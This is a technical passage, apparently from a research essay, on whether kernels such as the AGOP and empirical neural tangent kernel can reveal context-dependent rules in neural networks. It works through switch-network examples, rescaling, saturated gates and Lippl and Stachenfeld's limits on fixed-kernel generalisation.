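$$g = (1-c,\; c,\; x_2-x_1)$$

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 in context 0 and 0 in context 1, so its average square is ½. The average square is also ½ for $x_2$, and it is 2 for the context. The products of different entries all average to zero, so the AGOP is

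$$G = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix doesn't show which feature the output depends on in each context. If we swap the contexts, so that the output is $x_2$ in context 0 and $x_1$ in context 1, the gradient becomes $(c,\,1-c,\,x_1-x_2)$ but the AGOP stays the same.

The AGOP doesn't even show that the network uses one feature at a time. Consider the function

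$$\frac{x_1+(2c-1)\,x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

In context 1 it adds the features, and in context 0 it subtracts the second from the first, so both features affect every output. Its gradient is $\big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\,\tfrac{2c-1}{\sqrt2},\,\sqrt2\,x_2\big)$, which gives the same AGOP.

Distances reweighted by the AGOP have the same defect. The table compares three pairs of inputs to the switch network, with each input written as $(x_1,x_2,c)$. The feature gradient consists of the first two entries of the input gradient.

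| Pair | Outputs | Features used | Reweighted squared distance | Cosine of feature gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0) | 1 and 1 | $x_1$ and $x_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0) | 1 and 3 | $x_1$ and $x_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2 | 0 |

The first pair differs only in a feature that has no effect in context 0. The second pair differs in the feature that determines the output, and the third pair differs only in the context. The reweighted distance is the same for all three. The individual feature gradients separate the contexts, so we lose this information only when we average them. Including the context coordinate in the gradient would obscure it again, because the full gradients for the first pair are (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0 even though both inputs are in context 0.

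Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, describe a larger version of this problem, in which the target depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ if $x_0$ is positive, and on $x_9$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ otherwise. They say an ordinary recursive feature machine would identify all seven coordinates as relevant "without decomposing into the two cases". They expect similar structure in real tabular data, where some columns may matter when a certain variable is high and others when it is low.

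The list of seven coordinates is still useful, because if the input had a thousand coordinates, the AGOP would correctly discard the other 993. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) recommends RFMs as probes when only a few directions matter, provided that the target depends on them nonlinearly or there is more than one. The switch network meets both conditions. Averaging also does little harm when the same coordinates matter for every input. In photographs of faces, Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept only the 2% of pixels with the largest first-layer weights, a selection that closely tracks the AGOP. Networks retrained on those pixels did better than before in many of their tasks. A fixed set of pixels can work well if the eyes and mouth are in about the same place in every photograph.

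The AGOP can also show which variable acts as the switch. In the matrix above, the context has the largest entry. In the example with seven coordinates, Beaglehole and colleagues found that the AGOP's leading direction was $x_0$, and they used it to split the data before learning features for each part. But the size of the context's entry depends on how we code the context. If we code the contexts as −1 and 1, which gives the context mean zero and variance 1 like the features, the derivative with respect to it halves and its entry falls from 2 to ½. The AGOP is then half the identity matrix, so no direction stands out and the reweighted distance is the ordinary distance multiplied by a constant.

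The AGOP can also nearly omit a mechanism that the network rarely uses. If context 1 occurred in only 1% of inputs, the diagonal of the original AGOP would be 0.99, 0.01 and 2.

### Shared weights and shared features

The eNTK doesn't average over inputs, so it can separate the two contexts. The parameter gradient of the switch network is $\big((1-c)x_1,\,c\,x_2\big)$, which is (1, 0) for the input (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2) for (1, 2, 1), so the kernel value for this pair is 0. Within a context, the gradients of any two inputs whose outputs have the same sign have a cosine of 1, whatever the value of the unused feature.

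However, the eNTK depends on how a network computes its function, as we saw with the two networks for $\lvert x\rvert$. A network can also compute the switch with a single weight:

$$f(x_1,x_2,c) = w\,\big((1-c)\,x_1 + c\,x_2\big)$$

With $w = 1$, its output equals the original network's for every input. Its parameter gradient is the feature that the context selects, which is 1 for (1, 2, 0) and 2 for (1, 2, 1). The kernel value is now 2 and the cosine is 1, although the two outputs still depend on different features.

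Both kernel values correctly predict the effect of training. Suppose a small training step raises the output at (1, 2, 0) by 0.01. With separate weights, the output at (1, 2, 1) doesn't change. With a shared weight, it rises by 0.02. In both cases, a developer can therefore use the eNTK to predict whether a correction in one context will carry over to the other. But the eNTK measures whether the two inputs share weights, not whether they use the same features.

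In this example, a researcher can answer both questions by also comparing the feature gradients, whose cosine between contexts is 0 for both networks. A high eNTK cosine and a low feature-gradient cosine would indicate a single routine that reads different features in different contexts. In a language model, the researcher would first have to decide which activations to count as features.

None of the experiments described so far includes a case like this example, but the link between separate weights and zero similarity is not limited to it. Adam and colleagues derive a similar result for the loss kernel, which measures how the losses on two inputs vary together when the weights change at random. If two tasks depend on disjoint sets of weights, the covariance of their losses should be zero.

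Even when the kernel separates the contexts perfectly, its eigenvectors may not look like a context feature. With separate weights, the kernel is zero between inputs from different contexts. Up to scale, one eigenvector equals each input's $x_1$ in context 0 and is zero in context 1, and the other is zero in context 0 and equals each input's $x_2$ in context 1. Lin judged a language model's eigenvectors by their AUROC for known features. If $x_1$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, the first eigenvector is positive for half the inputs in context 0 and negative for the other half. Its AUROC for the context is then 0.5, no better than chance, though the absolute values of its entries would identify the context almost perfectly.

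With a shared weight, the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the list of the network's outputs, so it doesn't identify the context either.

### Words in common

A language model first looks up each token (a word or word fragment) in an embedding table that has one row of weights per token. A row has zero gradient for any text that doesn't contain its token. The table therefore contributes to the eNTK between two texts only through the tokens they share, and each token's contribution depends on how similar its backpropagated signals are in the two texts.

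Consider two prompts that contain the same two facts and the same 20 other words, but whose instructions each name a different fact. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each fact and each instruction as one token, and let all the signals point in the same direction. Suppose that the signal is 1 at the instruction and at the fact it names, 0 at the other fact, and 0.5 at each of the other words. Each prompt's kernel value with itself is

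$$1 + 1 + 20\times 0.25 = 7$$

The value between the prompts is 5, and only the 20 other words contribute to it. The prompts have a cosine of 0.71 at this layer, although their answers depend on different facts. A translation of the first prompt might share no tokens with it. Their cosine at this layer would then be 0, even if the rest of the model processed both in the same way.

These numbers are invented, but researchers have observed both effects in real models. As we saw, the first layer contributes nothing for additions with no number in common. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) used gradients of the loss with respect to the embedding table to trace a model's predictions to its training examples. In one case they compared two comments that both accuse someone of being too lazy to do something, one labelled toxic and the other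 not. The score was −9.2, negative because the labels differ, and the word "lazy" alone accounted for −7.6 of it.

The same study contains the best evidence for using embedding gradients. The training comment also shared the word "lazy" with a second toxic comment, which mentioned "the lazy days of summer". There, the word contributed only −0.25. The embedding of "lazy" is the same in all three comments, but its gradient passes back through every later layer and so depends on the rest of the text.

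Yeh and colleagues found the same with the word "not" in a task where the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The word's contribution was 0.34 between two examples in which it negated "like", and −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only". The gradient for "not" had a similar length in both cases, so the difference came mostly from its direction.

The kernel can also compare texts with different words through tokens that every input contains, such as the start and end tokens that many models add. Across two examples that both paired a complaint with a statement of dislike, these tokens contributed 1.15 to the similarity, compared with −0.05 when the second example was about learning the piano. Prompts to chat models usually contain shared formatting tokens that could have the same effect, so the first layer's contribution will rarely be exactly zero.

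Yeh and colleagues tested whether the gradients measured more than shared wording. They removed the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful for a prediction, retrained the model and measured the change in its prediction for the correct class. A larger drop means the method found more influential examples. The embedding method in the table uses the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text. The word-overlap method gives more weight to rare words and includes the loss derivatives.

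| Ranking method | Toxic comments | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding gradients | −0.099 | −0.198 |
| Word overlap | −0.067 | −0.004 |
| Last-layer gradients | −0.013 | 0.006 |
| Start and end tokens only | 0.016 | not reported |

Word overlap produced about two thirds of the effect of the embedding gradients for toxic comments, but had almost no effect for sentence inference, where a single "not" can reverse the answer. Similarity at the embedding table therefore reflects shared wording more in some tasks than in others. A study that compares contexts could check this by including prompts that give the same instruction in different words, and prompts that give different instructions in almost the same words.

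### Rescaled neurons

We saw earlier that rescaling a relu neuron's weights can change the eNTK without changing the function. For a single neuron $v\,\mathrm{relu}(ux)$ with $u$ positive, the kernel value of $x = 1$ with itself is $u^2+v^2$. With both weights equal to 1, this is 2. If we multiply $u$ by 3 and divide $v$ by 3, it becomes

$$3^2 + \left(\tfrac13\right)^2 \approx 9.11$$

For a single neuron, cosine normalisation removes the difference. It doesn't do so when two inputs share some neurons and not others, as we might expect of inputs from different contexts. Take the network

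$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_3)$$

with one input weight and one output weight per neuron, and the inputs P = (1, 1, 0) and Q = (1, 0, 1). Both use the first neuron, and each also uses one that the other doesn't. Each active neuron contributes 2, so $K(P,Q) = 2$, $K(P,P) = K(Q,Q) = 4$ and the cosine is 0.5. If we rescale the shared neuron by 3 and ⅓, the cosine rises to 9.11/11.11, or 0.82. If we instead rescale the other two neurons in the same way, it falls to 2/11.11, or 0.18. By choosing more extreme factors, we could give P and Q any cosine strictly between 0 and 1 without changing the function.

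The literature recognises the underlying problem. Because of this symmetry, Adam and colleagues warn that the size of individual weights or gradients is "not always meaningful on its own". Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, show where the symmetry enters the tangent kernel of a relu network. They describe the network by its paths, each of which has a strength equal to the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a neuron leaves every such product unchanged. The tangent kernel has the form

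$$K(x,x') = Z(x)\,P\,Z(x')^\top$$

Here $Z(x)$ depends on the input and on which neurons are active. The path kernel $P$ contains the inner products of the path strengths' gradients, so it depends only on the weights. For the single neuron above, the path strength is $uv$ and $P$ is $u^2+v^2$. Rescaling changes only $P$ in the formula.

The change in $P$ reflects a real difference in how the network trains. Lebeurrier and colleagues stress that two networks with the same function but different scales generally follow different paths under gradient descent. A small step on the rescaled neuron at $x = 1$ moves its output about 4.6 times as far. Lebeurrier and colleagues use this effect to speed up training by choosing a better scale at the start. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, their network reached the usual accuracy in about two thirds as many epochs. The difference is an artefact only if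 we take the kernel as a measure of how the network processes its inputs now.

Trained networks also don't have arbitrary scales. Weight decay penalises $u^2+v^2$, which for positive weights with a fixed product is smallest when $u=v$. Strong weight decay would therefore tend to undo rescalings like the ones above. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) notes a further restriction, that neurons sharing weights can't all be rescaled independently.

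Rescaling changes an AGOP over hidden activations, though not the AGOP over the raw inputs. Tripling a neuron's activation divides the gradient with respect to it by 3 and the neuron's diagonal entry in the AGOP by 9. The same problem arises without relus in a transformer's attention layers, where the value matrix and the output matrix act one after the other with no nonlinear function between them, so one can grow while the other shrinks. The point about attention, like the effect on the cosine of P and Q, follows from the algebra and not from measurements on trained networks.

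### Saturated gates

The switch network's context is an ordinary number that multiplies the features. A neural network would more often compute the switch with a gate, such as a sigmoid function that rises from 0 to 1:

$$f = (1-s)\,x_1 + s\,x_2, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m(c-1/2)}}$$

With $m = 20$, the gate $s$ is 0.00005 in context 0 and 0.99995 in context 1, so the outputs are almost exactly those of the switch network. But the gate's slope with respect to $c$ is only about 0.0009 at both points, so the context's entry in the AGOP falls from 2 to about 0.0000016. The AGOP therefore gives almost no weight to the variable that decides which feature the network uses. The ripple described earlier had the opposite effect, as its steep slopes gave an unimportant variable too much weight.

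The gate's weight is just as hard to detect with the eNTK. Changing $m$ from 20 to −20 would swap the contexts and reverse the network's behaviour. Yet at the input (1, 2, 1), the derivative of the output with respect to $m$ is only about 0.00002, against 2 for a weight multiplying $x_2$. Once these derivatives are squared, the gate's share of the kernel is negligible.

Attention in a language model can saturate in a similar way. If a model puts a proportion $p$ of its attention on one token, the derivative of $p$ with respect to that token's attention score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. So if a model selects the fact named in its instructions by putting almost all its attention on that fact, the gradients for the weights that make the selection could be very small.

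These calculations follow from the algebra, and we have no measurement of how much such gates distort either kernel in a trained model. In the closest published result, Charpiat and colleagues prove that if two inputs to a network without shared weights have the same parameter gradient, then all their "useful" activations are equal. An activation is useful if a small change in it would affect the output, so the proof doesn't cover activations whose effect passes through a fully saturated gate.

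The weights that set a saturated gate contribute almost nothing to the eNTK, but the gate still affects the gradients of the other weights. If each feature has its own weight, the weight on $x_1$ gets almost no gradient in context 1, and the weight on $x_2$ gets almost none in context 0. The eNTK between (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 1) is then near zero, as it should be. The tiny gradients of the gate's own weights are also accurate for small changes. A single ordinary training step would hardly affect which feature the network selects, so someone predicting the effect of that step could safely ignore changes to the gate.

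The same reasoning applies to targets that switch abruptly. Suppose that $x_0$ in the example by Beaglehole and colleagues affects the target only through its sign. The target then has zero slope along $x_0$ everywhere except at the jump, so its AGOP would omit $x_0$. A fitted kernel machine varies continuously across the jump, which explains how its AGOP could still include $x_0$.

### Large gradients

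An input with a long gradient can dominate the leading eigenvector, as C did in the first section's example. In the switch network with separate weights, suppose 50 inputs in context 0 have $x_1$ equal to 1 or −1, and one more has $x_1 = 10$. The eigenvalue for this context is the sum of the squared $x_1$ values, 150. The large input contributes 100 of that, so it accounts for two thirds of the eigenvector's squared length. If all the values of $x_2$ in context 1 were small, the leading eigenvector would be the one for context 0, and it would mostly reflect that one input.

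Cosine normalisation removes this problem, but it doesn't help when one group of weights has much larger gradients than the rest for every input. If one layer's gradients are ten times as long as the other's, and two inputs have a cosine of 1 in the layer with larger gradients and 0 in the other, their overall cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. Lin's small transformer had this kind of imbalance between its layers.

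Biases can have a similar effect, as they did in the two-neuron network. Adding an output bias of zero to the switch network raises the cosine for (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 1) from 0 to 0.32.

Yeh and colleagues measured how much biases matter in a small network that classified news articles. Apart from the embedding table, the network had 21,222 parameters, of which 102 were biases. They multiplied the size of each gradient by the learning rate and summed the results over the training data. The total was about 627,000 for the biases and 559,000 for all the other weights. But the biases moved much less during training, by 0.74 in total compared with 4.37, because their gradients pointed in different directions for different examples and mostly cancelled. Leaving the biases out improved the ranking of influential training examples. Removing the examples ranked as most helpful then lowered predictions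 by 0.065, compared with 0.036 when the biases were included.

They also found that the loss gradients of different articles became more alike in later layers, with the average cosine between two articles' gradients rising from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be unusually high in the first layer of this network but ordinary in the last, so researchers have to compare each cosine with typical values for the same layer.

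A small step of gradient descent does move the weights with the largest gradients furthest, and a correction to a shared bias does carry over to every context. But the size of a gradient doesn't show how important a weight is for distinguishing contexts. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for future research, raises the same concern about eigenvalues. Language models keep track of context such as the topic, the speaker and the emotional tone over long stretches of text. Greenspan and colleagues caution that the way a model organises such features need not match the order of a kernel's eigenvalues. A researcher who examines only the leading eigenvectors could therefore miss a context variable that affects much of the model's behaviour.

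## Can a learner with a fixed kernel generalise a context-dependent rule?

So far the problem has been to use a kernel to detect a context-dependent rule that a network already follows. A learner that still has to learn such a rule sees some combinations of context and input and must respond correctly to the others. If its kernel stays fixed, as a network's does in the lazy regime, the similarities it assigns between inputs can't adapt to the targets. Lippl and Stachenfeld work out what such a learner can do with a combination it has never seen.

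### Adding up familiar combinations

Each input is a combination of components, such as a shape and a colour, and the similarity of two inputs is assumed to depend only on how many components they share. A red circle is then exactly as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. This rules out prior knowledge, for example that red resembles orange, so the learner can generalise only from how the inputs combine their components. If the input encodes each component by setting one entry to 1, the assumption holds for a Gaussian kernel and for the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network at initialisation.

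For an input $x$, let $x_J$ be some subset $J$ of its components. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that every kernel model of this kind has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{J} f_J(x_J)$$

where the sum includes only those combinations that occurred together in at least one training example. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. The proof starts from the fact that a kernel model's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Each similarity splits into one part for every combination that the two inputs share, and collecting these parts gives the functions $f_J$. A combination that never occurred in training has no parts to collect, so it contributes nothing.

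With two components, the model computes $f_1 + f_2 + f_{12}$ on training inputs, up to a constant. The $f_{12}$ term lets it fit any training targets. On a new pair of components it computes only $f_1 + f_2$, the sum of a value for each component. This is enough to rank items, because the model can decide whether A beats C by subtracting their scores, but not to sort items into equivalence classes, where A = B and B = C should imply A = C.

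### A context and a cue

Let a context and a cue each be +1 or −1, and let the target be their product. The cue then has opposite meanings in the two contexts. The training set contains three of the four cases, and the kernel value is 3 for two shared components, 1 for one and 0 for none. With the cases in the order (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), kernel regression solves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = \frac17\begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ -4 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

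The missing case (−1, −1) has kernel values 0, 1 and 1 with the training cases, so the prediction is

$$0\cdot\tfrac57 - 1\cdot\tfrac47 - 1\cdot\tfrac47 = -\tfrac87$$

The correct answer for the missing case is +1, but the prediction is negative for every positive-definite kernel whose values are non-negative and increase with the number of shared components. This is because the missing case shares a component with each negative example and none with the positive one.

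The same learner does better if the target is the context itself. It predicts −2/7 for the missing case, which has the right sign but is much smaller in magnitude than the correct value of −1.

However, the three training cases don't determine the product rule. They also fit the rule "+1 only if both are +1", which makes −1 the right answer for the fourth. A fairer test trains the model on all four cases and adds a new context marker that also means −1. In training, the new marker appears only with the cue +1, where the target is −1, as with the old marker. For the new marker with the cue −1, the answer should be +1, but the same kernel predicts −17/37, or about −0.46. On a new pair, the model must use the same value for the cue −1 in every context, so it can't represent the reversal. Lippl and Stachenfeld say that these kernel models cannot solve a similar task with several markers for each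 context.

### When the context selects a feature

The switch network's rule, in which the context selects one of two features, is easier for a fixed kernel. Suppose a test input contains a new pair of features, but the learner has seen each of them in this context. It can then add one term for the context with the first feature and another for the context with the second. Each term gives the answer when the context selects its feature and is zero otherwise. A fixed kernel can therefore express the rule, but the learner may not find it.

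In Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiments, each feature had six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The test inputs paired a first feature from category 2 with a second feature from category 1, and the hardest version of the task excluded all nine such pairs from training. In context 1, where the first feature determines the category, 18 of the 27 remaining inputs belonged to category 1. In context 2, where the second feature determines it, 18 of the 27 belonged to category 2. A learner could therefore get two thirds of the training answers right from the context alone and memorise the rest, but it would get every test input wrong.

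They call this failure shortcut bias. Their kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the test inputs. In the hardest version, a model succeeded only if its kernel gave enough weight to pairs of components relative to single components. That relative weight depends on the network's depth and activation function. When training excluded only four of the nine pairs, the context predicted 9/16 of the answers, and many more kernels succeeded.

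Memorisation leak is a milder failure, in which the model finds the right rule but applies it too weakly. Suppose that each of two components stands for a hidden number and the target is their sum. The model fits the training pairs partly with the joint term $f_{12}$, which is missing for new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld consider training sets that contain every pair with at least one component from a chosen set of $p$ values. If the numbers average zero, both overall and within the chosen set, the predictions for new pairs equal the true sums multiplied by

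$$\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}, \qquad S = \frac{\kappa_1-\kappa_0}{\kappa_2-\kappa_0}$$

where $\kappa_2$, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_0$ are the kernel values for two, one and no shared components. With $S = 0.4$ and $p = 1$, the factor is 2/3, so the model predicts 4 when the true sum is 6. With $p = 4$, the factor rises to 0.89.

### Do trained networks fail in the same way?

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the theory on convolutional networks with images of digits, and on residual networks and vision transformers with CIFAR-10 photographs. Each component was an image from some category. On the addition task, predictions for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the error. On the context task, all three types of network did better than chance in the easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest. The below-chance result is good evidence for the shortcut,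 because a network that had merely failed to learn the rule would score near chance.

These networks were not lazy, meaning that their tangent kernels changed during training. In the convolutional networks, the relative weight of single components in the kernel changed substantially, and the formula did not predict the exact size of the error. The theory therefore describes the pattern of errors better than their size.

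*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) extends the theory to rules with exceptions. In its main example, the training pairs show each of nine items beating the next, with one exception in which item 6 also beats item 4. A kernel model gives every item a rank and compares new pairs by subtracting their ranks, while a separate term memorises the training pairs. The exception lowers the ranks of the items before it and raises those of the items after it. With strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, the model predicts that item 7 beats item 3.

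Cheng and Lippl found this mistake in the language model Qwen3.5-4B when they trained only its final layer. As they strengthened the regularisation, its answers for items 3 and 7 became systematically wrong, while its accuracy for items 1 and 3 never fell below chance. Training only the final layer keeps the features fixed, so this directly tests a fixed-kernel learner. When they fine-tuned whole models, accuracy on comparisons across the exception was also inconsistent, but the theory doesn't strictly cover that case.

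### How feature learning can escape the limit

Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on the equivalence task, which is to judge whether two items belong to the same class. Networks with large initial weights, which keep the kernel nearly fixed during training (lazy training), fitted the training pairs but failed on new ones. When the initial weights were a million times smaller, which lets the representation change during training, the networks generalised correctly.

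In the successful networks, each neuron had the same weights for equivalent items. This is because networks trained from small weights tend to use few distinct neurons. A neuron that responds to A with B and to B with C will also respond to A with C, even if that pair never occurred in training. The same mechanism could solve the new context marker problem, because a neuron that treats both markers alike would reverse the cue's meaning for both.

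Feature learning did not always help. Networks with the same small initial weights still failed the hardest version of the context task by using the same shortcut. Convolutional networks did not generalise on the equivalence task when the two digits occupied the same position, though they did better as the distance between the digits increased. Letting the kernel change therefore removes one restriction, but training must still favour the intended rule over a simpler one that fits the training data.

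A fixed kernel can also generalise a non-additive rule if someone builds suitable similarities into it. Mallinar and colleagues' Gaussian kernel did this for modular addition because their circulant transformation of the inputs made similarity depend on more than the number of shared components.

### Why a constant tangent kernel cannot learn features

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) explains why a very wide network may never develop such similarities by itself. In the tangent-kernel theory, a network with $n$ hidden neurons has output weights of about $1/\sqrt n$. The training signal reaches a hidden neuron through its output weight, so one training step changes the neuron's activation by about $1/\sqrt n$. As we saw earlier, these small changes are together enough to fit the data.

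The similarity between two inputs at the hidden layer is the average of $a_i(x)\,a_i(x')$ over the $n$ neurons, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. When every activation changes by only $1/\sqrt n$, this average also changes by about $1/\sqrt n$, so it stays fixed in the limit of large $n$. The network learns the task without changing which inputs its hidden layer treats as similar.

Pretraining in this limit is therefore useless for transfer. What a new final layer learns from the hidden activations depends only on the similarities between those activations, which pretraining doesn't change. Yang and Hu prove that fine-tuning the whole network doesn't help either. They also computed the limit for Word2Vec, a method that learns vectors for words from text. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states looked random, while in a limit with feature learning the two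 groups separated.

Their main theorem covers many ways of scaling the initial weights and learning rate with width. If training neither diverges nor leaves the output unchanged, the infinite-width network either learns features or trains with a constant kernel, but not both. The proof assumes particular smooth activation functions and a training time that doesn't grow with width.

The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* presents the argument in plainer terms. One commenter reasonably objected that interpretability researchers often find features in combinations of neurons, which could change even if each neuron barely changes. The post's author conceded that some combinations do change, including the one that forms the output, but argued that almost all others do not. The author also conceded that a constant kernel allows a trivial kind of transfer, since training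 on the second task starts from the function learned on the first. This helps only if the two tasks require similar outputs for the same inputs. If the sign of the second task's targets were reversed, the transfer would be harmful, even though the same features would be useful.

### The mean-field alternative

A network can learn features even at infinite width. The mean-field limit of a network with one hidden layer uses the smaller output scale mentioned earlier, $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and a learning rate proportional to $n$. Training then changes each activation by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the similarities between inputs in the hidden layer can change.

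In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren describe this limit by relating a single neuron to the rest of the network. Each neuron has little effect on the output, so it responds to a background that is the sum of the other neurons' contributions. Solving the theory means finding a distribution of neurons that produces the background they respond to.

They illustrate this with a wide two-layer network. After training it, they trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each against the fixed background of the finished network. Together, the new neurons had almost the same distribution of weights as the original ones and achieved a similar loss. When the background was a network closer to the kernel limit, the new neurons did not match that network.

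Dmitry and Lauren also report that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel used a mean-field analysis to derive the wave-based solution to modular addition and predict how much data a network needs to find it. The analysis assumes Bayesian learning, which samples networks that fit the data instead of training one by gradient descent. The mean-field calculations are harder than those for a constant kernel and work best for shallow networks.

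Real networks have finite width, so Dmitry and Lauren ask which limit better describes a given mechanism rather than which limit a network belongs to. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) likewise treats the difference between lazy and feature learning as a matter of degree, with a parameter that moves training gradually from the first to the second.

### What this means for a kernel measured after training

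These limits apply to a kernel that stays fixed while the network learns. An eNTK measured after training is different because learning has already shaped it. A network that computes the product of context $c$ and cue $u$ shows how much this matters:

$$f(c,u) = \Big(\frac{c+u}{2}\Big)^2 - \Big(\frac{c-u}{2}\Big)^2 = cu$$

The network has two hidden neurons that square their inputs, with input weights of ±½ and output weights of 1 and −1. Its parameter gradients at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are identical, and both are perpendicular to the gradients at the other two inputs. The eNTK is therefore 9 for two inputs that share both components, 0 if they share one and 9 if they share none. Kernel regression on the three training cases now gives the correct answer of +1 for (−1, −1), because this input is equivalent to (1, 1) under the kernel.

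The success doesn't show that a learner could have found the rule with a fixed kernel, because the kernel came from trained weights that already encoded the rule. A study that the forum discussion attributes to Maddox and colleagues also used a tangent kernel from a trained network. The researchers trained the network on one task before computing the kernel for others, and noted that this training helped the network learn good representations.

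A trained network can also follow a rule that its kernel can't extend to new cases. The product $cu$ equals $\tfrac12\big(\lvert c+u\rvert - \lvert c-u\rvert\big)$, which a network can compute with four relu neurons, one for each case. No weight affects more than one case, so the kernel is zero between different cases. Kernel regression on three of the cases therefore predicts 0 for the fourth, although the network itself outputs +1.

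Fine-tuning a pretrained model can combine a nearly fixed kernel with learned features. Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel sometimes stays nearly constant during fine-tuning, but by then the network has already learned features in pretraining. If pretraining has made two differently worded instructions similar under the kernel, a correction under one may carry over to the other without further feature learning. If the kernel mostly reflects shared words, the limits on generalising to new combinations are likely to return. The prompt comparisons suggested earlier for separating wording from meaning could show which is the case before fine-tuning begins.

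## How have the kernels been modified to separate contexts?

The eNTK sums contributions from every layer, and the AGOP averages over every input. Both steps can hide the effect of a context, and most of the modifications below undo one of them. The table shows why researchers proposed each modification and what they have tried it on.

| Modification | Original purpose | Tried on |
|---|---|---|
| eNTK of one layer | Stop layers with large gradients from dominating | Small networks that add numbers; a small language model |
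| eNTK of all hidden states | Explain why gradient descent fails to learn parts of a task | Recurrent networks; one attention block |
| Kernel of open gates | Explain what relu networks store in their gates | Image classifiers |
| AGOP within the branches of a tree | Learn different features for different groups of inputs | Tabular data |
| Parameter-side kernel within clusters | Find circuits that a network uses only in some contexts | Nothing yet |

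Only the last two modifications address context directly, and neither comes with tests on a language model. The layerwise eNTK was tested on a language model, but for finding grammatical features, not for comparing contexts.

### One layer at a time

The layerwise eNTK, or one restricted further to a single attention head or neuron, can locate the effect of a context. To see how, give the switch network a weight matrix $W$ that processes the two features $x = (x_1, x_2)$ and an output weight $v$:

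$$z = Wx, \qquad f = v\,\big((1-c)\,z_1 + c\,z_2\big)$$

With $W$ equal to the identity and $v = 1$, the outputs are the same as before. When the features (1, 2) appear in contexts 0 and 1, the incoming activations at $W$ are identical, but the backpropagated signals are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the kernel value at $W$ is zero. At $v$, the kernel value is the product of the two outputs, $1 \times 2 = 2$.

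| Weights | Between contexts | Context 0 with itself | Context 1 with itself | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| $v$ | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 6 | 9 | 0.27 |

The cosines computed separately for each layer show that the two contexts use different weights before the network selects a feature and the same weight afterwards. The overall cosine of 0.27 is not representative of either layer.

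The layerwise cosines also don't change when we rescale whole layers. Dividing $W$ by 3 and multiplying $v$ by 3 leaves every output unchanged but lowers the overall cosine from 0.27 to 0.005. The cosine stays at 0 for $W$ and at 1 for $v$. Rescaling individual neurons can still change a layer's cosine.

Restricting the kernel also helps with saturated gates, whose weights contribute almost nothing to the full eNTK. If the kernel includes only the earlier gate's weight $m$, cosine normalisation removes the difference in size. For the features (1, 2), the cosine between the two contexts is −1, because increasing $m$ lowers the output in one context and raises it in the other. In a real model, rounding errors could obscure gradients this small.

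A post on the blog Fruit of Preterition suggests also using the two factors of each layer's kernel separately. At $W$, the cosine between the two contexts is 1 for the activations and 0 for the signals. The layer therefore receives the same information in both, but the rest of the network uses different parts of it. The post's author guesses that the activation factor is better for finding features and the whole layer's kernel for finding circuits, but hasn't tested this.

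The best evidence that layerwise kernels can locate a computation still comes from Lin's small transformer, where the kernels matched the known order of the steps in modular addition. A comparable test for context would need a model in which researchers already know where the selection happens.

### Including the hidden states

The ordinary eNTK describes changes in the output, so it ignores any change to a hidden activation that the output doesn't currently depend on. *The Global Empirical NTK* removes this restriction by treating all the activations, for all inputs, as one long vector $h$. The network's equations become a single constraint $F(h, x, w) = 0$, which holds when every activation equals the value that the network computes for it. If the weights change slightly, $h$ has to change as well for the constraint to keep holding. Working out the change in $h$ after a gradient step gives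 the global-state kernel:

$$\mathrm{NTK}_S = \mathcal{P}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{P}^\top, \qquad \mathcal{P} = (D_hF)^{-1}, \qquad \mathcal{K} = (D_wF)(D_wF)^\top$$

Here $D_hF$ and $D_wF$ are the derivatives of the constraint with respect to the activations and the weights. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ describes the immediate effect of the weights on the activations they produce, and $\mathcal{P}$ describes how those effects spread through the rest of the network. When weights act only by multiplying vectors, as in most networks, $\mathcal{K}$ consists of inner products of those vectors and can be computed without a backward pass. Freezing some of the weights changes $\mathcal{K}$ but not $\mathcal{P}$.

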